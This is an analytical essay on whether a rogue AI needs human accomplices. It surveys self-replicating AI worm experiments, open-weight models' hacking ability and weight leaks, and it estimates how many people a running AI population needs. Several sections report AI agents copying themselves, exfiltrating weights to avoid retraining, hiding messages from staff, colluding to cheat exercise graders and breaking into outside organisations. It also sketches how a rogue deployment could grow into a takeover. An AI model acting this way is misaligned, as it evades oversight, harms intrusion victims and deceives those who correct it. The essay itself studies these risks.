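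The researchers released the worm into an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. Five of the 33 represented machines with processors good enough to run the model. They ran the test 15 times, each time starting from one machine and lasting seven days with no human involvement. On average, the worm correctly identified a weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and installed itself on 20.4, or about 62% of the network. It usually needed around five days to reach half the machines.

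Only 44% of individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The model often chose the right attack but made a mistake in the code. The worm spread as far as it did because other copies kept returning to machines where earlier attempts had failed, and one would eventually succeed. A human intruder would instead get bored or move on to a more promising target.

The worm could also exploit flaws that its model had not learned about in training. The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in 2026, after training had ended. The worm read the published descriptions and took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Companies often take weeks to install a fix, so a worm that can exploit a flaw within days of its announcement would find many of them unprotected.

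The network was easy to attack, however. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or a system for detecting intruders. Guan and colleagues call the unrestricted connections a worst case, since many companies divide their networks to stop intruders from moving around. The researchers also wrote tools to help the model install itself, because it kept making errors without them. With the tools, it succeeded on 88% of the machines it had taken over. The worm did have one disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately gave it no way to hide.

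The most important simplification was that every copy of the worm in the 15 main runs used a shared pool of processors belonging to the laboratory. The researchers did this because they had 30 processors and wanted to run several imitation networks at once. In a separate test, the worm got its model running on a seized processor in 22 of 32 attempts. They argue that the shared pool made the worm faster but did not help it spread further, because a copy that can't start its own model can use one that is already running. That seems reasonable as long as at least one such model stays online, but none of the 15 runs showed a worm surviving for a week on stolen processors alone.

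### What zero marginal cost means

Guan and colleagues say that each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra. Somebody has to build the worm and pay for the computer that runs the first copy, but after that the victims supply the processors and the electricity.

The claim matters because attackers have usually had to choose between cheap attacks and tailored ones. A skilled team can study one company and find a way in, but its time is expensive, so it concentrates on valuable targets. An ordinary worm attacks machines indiscriminately at almost no cost, but it only gets into those with the flaws it was built to exploit. A worm that tailors its attack to each machine at no extra cost could go after targets too small to interest a skilled hacker, such as a dentist's office.

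At the prices used earlier, an escaped AI would save $14,600 a month for each server it didn't have to rent, but it could still run short of processors. In the Toronto network, 28 of the 33 machines could not run the model, and each new target required hundreds of calls to it. When the worm took over a small connected device, it gained another machine to attack from, but that machine added calls to the model without adding processing power to handle them. Past a certain point, such a worm can grow only as fast as it captures processors that can run the model. Those processors are expensive, and their owners have more reason to monitor them than owners of small connected devices do.

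An agent is also more likely to lose a hijacked machine than a rented one. A hosting company usually leaves a paying customer alone, while an owner who discovers a worm will try to remove it. The worm could replace lost machines without spending money, but this would take processor time, and each new break-in would risk detection.

### Fifteen television boxes

Anthropic researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman asked whether an AI could spread through cheap household devices without using data-centre processors. The company published their results on 12 October 2026. The work consisted of several separate experiments, and no small model jumped from one television to the next in any of them.

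One experiment tested whether the devices could run a model at all. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the researchers ran Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 across 15 unbranded Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model was too big for any one box, so each held a slice. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a short email of 400 tokens would take about 17 minutes. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the research, notes that people, not an AI, sliced and installed the model.

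In another experiment, a model with nine billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B, did the installing. It set up a running model on eight of nine kinds of hardware, from hobbyists' circuit boards to Apple computers and data-centre processors. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when the model passed notes on earlier attempts from one generation to the next, even though its weights stayed the same. A population of such agents could therefore get better at spreading without retraining, by keeping a text file of what had gone wrong.

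The experiment on spreading used eight imitation Android devices in Google's cloud, each with a maintenance connection that required no password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, installed a working model on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. But the model it installed was Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundredth of its size. GLM-5.2 itself takes up more than a terabyte and ran throughout on a separate server. Switching off that server would probably have stopped the spread, because none of the other open-weight models tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller ones could ask a larger model for help but didn't make good use of it.

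In both Anthropic's experiment and Palisade's experiment with Claude, a strong model put a weaker one on the new machine. Neither experiment shows a strong model reproducing itself. An AI that spread this way would leave behind weaker models, and they would still depend on a server that it had to rent, steal or borrow.

Centrum.cz calls the open connection the weakest part of the demonstration, since the most complete result came from imitation devices with that connection open. But this setup is more realistic than it sounds for this type of device, because some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with the same connection open, and the operators of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, exploited it.

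Speed is a more serious problem. At the rate the boxes achieved, Anthropic estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new host, and Gemma 71 to 150 hours. An ordinary worm can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 years of an agent's time, but the copies would be working at the same time. If their number doubled every week, one copy would become 133,000 in about four months if nobody removed any.

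Anthropic chose that number because a botnet as large as Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with 15 devices to each copy. Together, the devices would have roughly the computing power of 40 H100s, data-centre processors that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Tom's Hardware is right to find this unimpressive. At the rental price of $2.50 an hour used earlier, 40 H100s would cost $73,000 a month, which is the rent for five servers. An AI would save only that much by spending months taking over two million living-room devices. The hugely damaging botnet that Amodei fears would need much better machines.

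An AI that only wanted to avoid deletion might still find hijacked machines useful. Somebody can close five rented accounts in an afternoon, but two million hijacked TV boxes would be harder to clean up because most of their owners don't know that a TV box can have a security problem. Tom's Hardware also suggests a faster design, in which ordinary code does the routine work and a model runs only when something unexpected happens.

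Anthropic expects cheap hardware to run more capable models soon. It projected that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the whole sequence by the end of 2026. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the company expects small models that spread their own weights to appear soon afterwards. The projection rests on a general index of AI capability, which may not track this skill well, and a model able to spread itself would still run very slowly on a TV box.

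Palisade's results suggest the date is plausible. Qwen3.6-27B is already below 30 billion parameters, and it copied itself along a chain of four machines when each had a data-centre processor. Small models seem to lack the ability to do this on poor and unfamiliar hardware. Anthropic itself cautions that it has not shown an AI spreading by itself across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

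### Agents that nobody told to spread

In all four groups' main tests, a person told the agent to copy itself. Anyone who did this outside a laboratory, wanting the copies to escape human control, would be a willing helper. The agents needed no human help after the instruction, which suggests that one such person might be enough, at least while there are badly protected machines with suitable processors. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether an agent would start copying itself unasked.

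In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of how far tests like these can be trusted. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to a loss of control, including autonomous replication. For each study, they asked whether it measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered all of that property and whether the result would hold in the real world.

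The review gives the evidence on autonomous replication its lowest grade, "Speculative". It found only two studies, and counts the Fudan experiment as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate and AISI's *RepliBench* as weak evidence that they can't. Under the review's rules, the two cancel out. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is.

Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so they did not grade the Palisade, Toronto or Anthropic experiments. All three are further evidence that AI systems can do at least part of the job, and including them would probably make the verdict on ability more positive. But the reviewers' main criticism was that no study came close enough to real conditions, and this applies to the newer experiments too, because the researchers prepared every target. The reviewers accept that this may be unavoidable.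 The obvious way to test whether a worm can spread across the real internet is to release one, which no responsible researcher will do.

The review focuses on what AI systems can do because there is less research on what they tend to do. It found two studies on self-preservation, both of which put models into contrived crises, and rated the evidence "Weakly plausible". Air and colleagues recount that in one study, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that the company would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it tried in 0.5% of trials. The Fudan researchers also saw some agents copy themselves without being told to, after discovering during another task that somebody planned to shut them down.

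These results show that a model can treat copying itself as a way to protect its goals, but not how often an agent doing ordinary work would face such a situation or recognise it. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests, even as models became much better at the tasks involved, which is mildly reassuring. However, an agent that will finish its task in an hour has little to gain from a second copy, so tests of agents with long-running goals and something in their way would be more informative.

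ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes an August 2026 test in which researchers told several agents to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None of the agents knew about the others. When their work began to conflict, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours to attack one another, although nobody had mentioned malware. They also shut down processes that the other models were using and tried to hide their code. Spreading hostile programs inside a virtual machine is far less than copying their own weights onto the internet, but the agents had turned to self-replication to finish a programming job.

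Agents have also broken into real organisations. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic found three such incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. That is only about one in 47,000, but companies now run agents so often that even this rate could produce many incidents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't try to copy their own weights, which they would have had to steal, but an agent built on an open-weight model could download its weights.

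## Are the freely available models capable enough?

The argument that an AI needs no accomplice to escape is strongest for open-weight models, but developers keep secret the models most able to seize power. It is unclear whether open-weight models are good enough to be a serious threat, or soon will be. The secret models may need a person to smuggle them out, or they may be able to gain power without leaving their developer's computers.

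### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and frontier models in months, by finding when the frontier reached the level of the best open-weight model. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

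The gap in hacking, which matters more for an escape, seems a little larger. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated it at four to seven months. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to plan a long attack by itself, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

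These figures may be too low for skills that no public test covers. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, so a model can do well on them without being as good at similar tasks.

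Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, compares well with leading models on some tests and less well on others. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. But a joint test by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed an attack on The Last Ones, a deliberately vulnerable test network, in one of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model had completed it before April. Moonshot has since published Kimi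 K3's weights.

Open-weight models can already do some damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks still need human help, but only one click from the victim.

Skills other than hacking matter too. An AI directing unskilled workers through cameras, as Cotra suggested, would have to see how parts fit together. Epoch AI tested this with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Models' scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

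### The hardware they need

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Compressed to four bits each, a common compromise between size and quality, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H100 processors has 640 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 would need three such servers, which would cost about $44,000 a month at the rental price used earlier. GLM-5.2, compressed the same way, would take up about 370 gigabytes and fit on one server. Thickstun's objection that few places can host the smartest models therefore has some force for Kimi K3, but much less for GLM-5.2.

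Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long attack on a test network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take longer to catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that they trailed the frontier by a year or less, and its newer scores fit this pattern. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, which fits on a top gaming card when compressed, scored 145 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026. Frontier models passed that level between February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142, and April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147.

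If the pattern holds, a gaming computer could run a model as good as today's frontier models in about a year. But a general score doesn't reliably predict particular skills. In Palisade's hacking test, a newer and even smaller Qwen model did much better than this one.

### What the frontier can do

AISI's hardest test network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in earlier tests, planted no route for an attacker to find. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must work out for itself how to gain full control of the Windows computers in the research division (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

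*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models designed experiments, built their own tools and combined what they learned from different parts of the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass the test.

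The test left out much of what a real attacker would face. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI intended, so the results are weak evidence of whether they could have got in from outside. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, he thinks the newest models could perhaps get into some British company networks by themselves, and notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

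Other tests show a similar mix of strengths and limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. *Too dangerous for public?* (Akshay E, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating when it unveiled the model on 3 September 2026.

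Haigh assumes a lag of four to six months and expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's launch, the different estimates of the lag give these dates:

| Estimate | Lag | Open-weight match for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | January 2027 |
| AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 |
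| Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 months | March to April 2027 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | May to July 2027 |

The later dates seem more likely for hacking. AISI cautions that its July result doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that frontier models made from April onwards. The lag is also measured from a model's release, so open-weight models are further behind any models that companies use only internally.

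By the time an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra, defenders will have had months to use GPT-6 Astra, or something better, to find and fix flaws in their software. But Boston 25 News notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to make such repairs. An agent looking only for somewhere to run could target the slowest of these organizations, though few would own the processors it needs.

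### Leakers and thieves

If somebody published GPT-6 Astra's weights, the lag would disappear immediately. Less capable models have leaked before. In March 2023, about a week after Meta started sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of its models. Neither leaker seems to have been trying to help an AI escape, but a leak would make a dangerous model freely available whatever the leaker's motive.

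One leaker may no longer be enough at some companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says that, as of May 2026, access to model weights at Anthropic and OpenAI required two people's approval. An employee who wanted to leak a model would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. If one employee in a thousand were willing, both members of a random pair would be willing in about one case in a million, though conspirators would not choose their partners at random.

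A foreign intelligence service might be able to steal the weights from outside, but it would presumably want to keep the model for itself, so the model would still be under human control. If the model later escaped, perhaps because the service had removed its safeguards or guarded it badly, the service would have helped it unwittingly.

A leaked or stolen model would also still have to find hardware, whereas it already has plenty at the company that made it.

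### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their hacking exercises and broke into Hugging Face while still running on OpenAI's own computers. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the agents found a way to leave each other messages inside OpenAI's systems and used it to share methods and login details. Staff who didn't know about the messages then deleted them while repairing a server. Within two days the agents had set up another message board, and they eventually got onto the internet and into Hugging Face's servers.

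Cotra took part in an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. By her account, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were working together, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to learn more about the program that scored their exercises so that they could cheat, and they weren't trying to free themselves.

Some security experts think calling the agents "rogue" gives them too much credit. Misra told Boston 25 News that the agents did exactly what they were trained to do, and communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Misra also called the security of the test environment extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

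Better security would probably have prevented the attack. That makes the episode weaker evidence that agents could break out of a well-guarded system, but it doesn't show that agents need accomplices. The people at OpenAI who set the exercises and left gaps in the barrier didn't mean to help agents attack another company, and an AI doesn't need a disloyal employee if careless ones are enough.

One of Cotra's findings fits less well with Misra's point about training. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others, and many helped the group even when this didn't help with their own task. Training may well have produced that habit, though OpenAI didn't ask for it.

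Anthropic's incidents fit the sceptics' account better. Anthropic (2026) reported three break-ins in July, then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. The only other case as serious was a fourth that it had identified in August. In every run, a single model was attempting an exercise, and people had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with a public software library. It tried to find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for the sign-up, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. It uploaded a malicious program, which 15 systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model never pursued anything beyond its exercise, but it got past an obstacle that might once have required hiring a person.

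### Taking over from inside

An agent trying to keep running for its own purposes might do best to stay where it was. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside the four companies it studied plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. According to 80,000 Hours, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude estimated that the company would catch such a model within days, or at most weeks.

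The companies had some influence over this assessment. They could withdraw without public notice, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and had little bearing on the result. Because this process mostly favoured the companies, the alarming half of the conclusion is easier to trust than the reassuring half. The reassuring half is also out of date, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months, and the assessment came before both Astra models.

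In August 2026, after the Hugging Face investigation, Cotra described how a small rogue deployment might grow into a takeover. She thought frontier agents would probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, though she didn't predict a takeover by then. These agents could bring newer, more capable models into their group and try to make sure they shared its aims. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company and the development of later models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models so completely that the group could seize hard power.

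This scenario doesn't require willing helpers. Employees would keep buying processors, paying for electricity and training stronger models because their company has to compete. That would help the rogue agents far more than a leaker could, since a leaker supplies one model and no computers. A sympathetic employee might matter most if the company discovered the agents and had to decide whether to stop using its best systems.

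The weakest step is probably where the agents win over their successors. AI companies struggle to give new models the aims they want, even though they control the whole training process, and a hidden group would have to do better in secret. The July agents also had little in common beyond wanting to pass their exercises, which wouldn't give them a reason to spend years taking over a company. Cotra argues that agents had become so much more ambitious and cooperative in six months that another jump of that size could give them a reason to try very hard to stay hidden. That is possible, but one episode can't show that the trend will continue.

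### What help each kind still needs

Someone has to start an open-weight model, but that person might only want help with an ordinary task such as bookkeeping. The model then needs processors, which it could get from suppliers or victims. A model with secret weights needs someone to leak or steal them only if it has to run on hardware its developer doesn't control and can't steal them itself. If it stays inside the company, it needs the staff to keep doing their jobs. Either kind of model might still have to pay or deceive people to do physical work, but neither clearly needs a willing helper just to keep running.

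Human thieves may also become less important. Once open-weight models can hack as well as GPT-6 Astra, an agent built on one could itself try to steal a frontier model's weights. But the companies it attacks can defend themselves with newer and better models, so its success might still depend on an insider.

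## How many people does a running AI population need?

An escaped AI needs people to keep the power on and replace what breaks, whether it rents machines, hijacks them or never leaves its developer's data centre. Ajeya Cotra thinks somebody should count those people. In her debate with Lee, she asked how many humans could die today without affecting the AIs. The rest are the headcount, the smallest number of people whose work keeps a given population of AIs running. Cotra guessed that today's AIs need tens of millions. Lee didn't dispute this, but neither of them had an actual count.

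The headcount is enough only if the right people survive. A plague that killed half of humanity at random would leave four billion people, but so many crews would lose someone essential that the AIs might still fail.

### One in 400, or one in a million

Suppose a running AI population needs 20 million people today. The world has a little over eight billion people, so an AI that everyone knew to be hostile would need about one person in 400 to keep working for it. If better machines cut the number of people needed to 8,000, the share would fall to one in a million.

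| People needed | Share of humanity |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 in 400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 8,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 800 | 1 in 10 million |

If an AI population needed one in every 400 people to keep it running, it would take a mass movement to supply enough knowing supporters. Without one, the AI would have to rely on workers who had never heard of it or were afraid to stop. If it needed only one in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, a cult could supply them. Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan in 1995, roughly one person in 12,500, although most of them knew nothing about its attacks. Coercion also gets easier with smaller numbers, since an AI could assign a copy of itself to watch each of 8,000 workers all day. This is why Cotra thinks a few defectors or coerced people become so important once the headcount is in the thousands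 or hundreds. Willing helpers matter most when the AI needs few people but still can't do all the work without them.

This would be harder than it looks from the fractions. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help, there would be 800,000 helpers, a hundred times the 8,000 in the example. But at that rate a chipmaker with 80,000 employees would have only eight, and a power station with 300 staff would probably have none. Sympathisers could retrain and move, but some of these jobs take years to learn, and somebody else would have to hire them or let them take over.

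The helpers would also have to work together. An AI could probably plan their shifts and order their spare parts better than most human organisers, but it would have trouble keeping 8,000 people quiet. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of giving the plan away in a given year, the chance of it staying secret for that year would be about one in 3,000. Secrecy would matter less after an open break with humanity, but then the helpers would have to defend every mine and power station they were running. The headcount includes only the people needed to do the work if nobody tries to stop them.

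The number of people needed also depends on how many AIs there are and how long they have to last. A handful of technicians might keep one data centre running for a month. Keeping it running until its processors wear out, in perhaps five to seven years, would take more people and a supply of parts, but no chip engineers. Replacing the processors would require the whole chip supply chain, and expanding would also require builders. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians among the workers needed to open new data centres. So a small group of fugitive AIs might get by without new chips, and with far fewer than tens of millions of people, but only for a few years.

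### What zero would mean

Cotra (2026) calls an AI population self-sufficient only if it could keep copying itself indefinitely without people. She introduced the idea in *Self-sufficient AI* because she found arguments about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived too vague to settle.

"Indefinitely" rules out an AI that relies on stockpiles. At first the AIs could fit more copies onto existing chips by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more chips and power stations. Cotra adds that they would need to find substitutes for materials that ran short and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. The definition also requires that machines already do the work. An AI that could run every power station isn't self-sufficient while people still run them, although Cotra notes that it might find a creative way to cope.

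Another post in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter that Cotra edits, describes three thresholds on the way to full automation. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce anything without people, however slowly. Farming hasn't reached it, because without people the tractors would sit idle and output would fall by 100%. Machines reach "parity" when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess is already at supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a good program.

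Bare self-sufficiency is closer to adequacy than to supremacy. AIs that could survive alone might still be much slower and poorer without people, which would give them some reason to keep people around. Self-sufficiency could therefore arrive before machines appeared to have taken over the economy. Cotra expects a period in which robots do much of the work and nobody is sure whether the few humans still working are replaceable.

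Cotra proposed a weaker, intermediate milestone to Lee, in which an AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. She suggested a thousand such people, and later explained that she was also imagining millions of robots, with humans filling the gaps. Lee thought even thousands of people would be far too few, because the leftover jobs are scattered around the world. He guessed that a society run by AI through earpieces would need tens of millions of people.

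That is about the same as Cotra's guess for today. On Lee's account, earpieces would change who could do the work much more than how many people it took. This would still help an AI with willing supporters, because a sympathiser could fill whichever job was empty, but it would not ease the shortage of sympathisers.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and says it might happen within five. In her January 2026 essay, she wrote that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AIs could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He thinks 20 years is the earliest plausible date, puts the chance by then below 10%, and gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

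Much of the gap comes from what they expect to happen first. Cotra expects AI to automate AI research within several years. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so the main remaining work would be to build enough machines and put AIs in charge of them. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold up the AI industry for more than a couple of years once AIs could do the work.

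Lee thinks that last job is the slow part. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. If a company unveiled the prototype tomorrow, by his estimate there wouldn't be that many robots until 2036 at the earliest, when Cotra's ten years end. She could still be right if far fewer robots were enough, or if AIs designed and built the factories much faster than people do.

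### What robots can do in late 2026

The best-known recent result comes from Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, the model succeeded 96% of the time when robots sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. A made-up example shows how much the last few percent matter for replacing workers. Suppose each robot replaces one person, handles 100 parts an hour, and needs a human for three minutes whenever it fails. If all 20 million jobs in the AI supply chain were like this, the headcount would fall as follows.

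| Success rate | Robots per human minder | People still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 5 | 4 million |
| 99% | 20 | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 200 | 100,000 |
| 99.992% | 2,500 | 8,000 |

At 96%, robots would replace most workers, but an AI would still depend on millions of people. The table's figures are favorable to robots because they are based on one person looking after 2,500 of them, even if the robots are on different continents. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, who heads DeepMind's robotics work, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones. A robot workforce would need both to replace everyone.

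The trial provides little evidence about repair, because sorting is the same job every time and repairs deal with unexpected problems. DeepMind's laboratory tests were more varied and the results more uneven. The model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took a hanging mug down and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. This was a large improvement on its predecessor, which never managed the lid or the dustpan, but clearing a blocked mine conveyor is harder than sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The model also runs on cloud servers, so a robot might be unable to mend a broken network cable if its own connection depends on that cable.

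Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, including every episode of playing a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All the models could walk to a goal without disturbing the packages in the way.

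The models were very bad at picking things up. In 90 attempts across all the models, they got five dishes into the dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, notes that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it had squeezed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. When the researchers added a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once. Such a robot would be poorly suited to a chip factory full of delicate equipment. The test was a simulation in which no motors wore out, so it can't address Lee's worry about robots that need constant repairs.

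On real robots, general-purpose models are slow and expensive. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, whose business is evaluating robot models, reports that the best one fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark. Each success takes about half an hour and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten, taking three minutes and $12 for each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter. Three months is a short period for judging a trend, but general-purpose models became good at this work at about that time.

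Robots are further behind at maintenance than at sorting. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of the field as of February, found no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, a job much like replacing a failed server. The nearest commercial example was at the battery maker CATL, which claimed 99% reliability for humanoid robots plugging connectors into battery packs. Rivière and Denain thought the main bottleneck was getting a robot that has learned a job in one place to do it somewhere else with different objects. Factories can get around this by arranging everything to suit the robot, but that isn't possible at a collapsed mine or a storm-damaged power line.

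### Bodies, brains and production lines

Some of the new evidence supports Cotra's view that robots are limited more by their brains than their bodies. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve where Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Better control software, with the same model, raised its successes from five in ten to ten in ten and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to four. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the man who devised a set of dexterity tests says he wildly underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The robots learned these skills from recordings of people operating them remotely, so their bodies must already have been able to make the movements.

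This weakens Lee's point about touch, at least for tasks that a person can do through a robot, but it doesn't affect his other point, that the bodies cost too much and break too often. Speed also remains a problem. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the first Astra model had to pause for seconds at a time to think about its next movement and was far too large to run on board a robot.

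Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The number is rising, but estimates of it differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two estimates of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026, 19,100 and 22,000, and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body later put China's total above 40,000. The estimates differ partly because manufacturers disagree about whether a robot with a human-looking torso on wheels is a humanoid.

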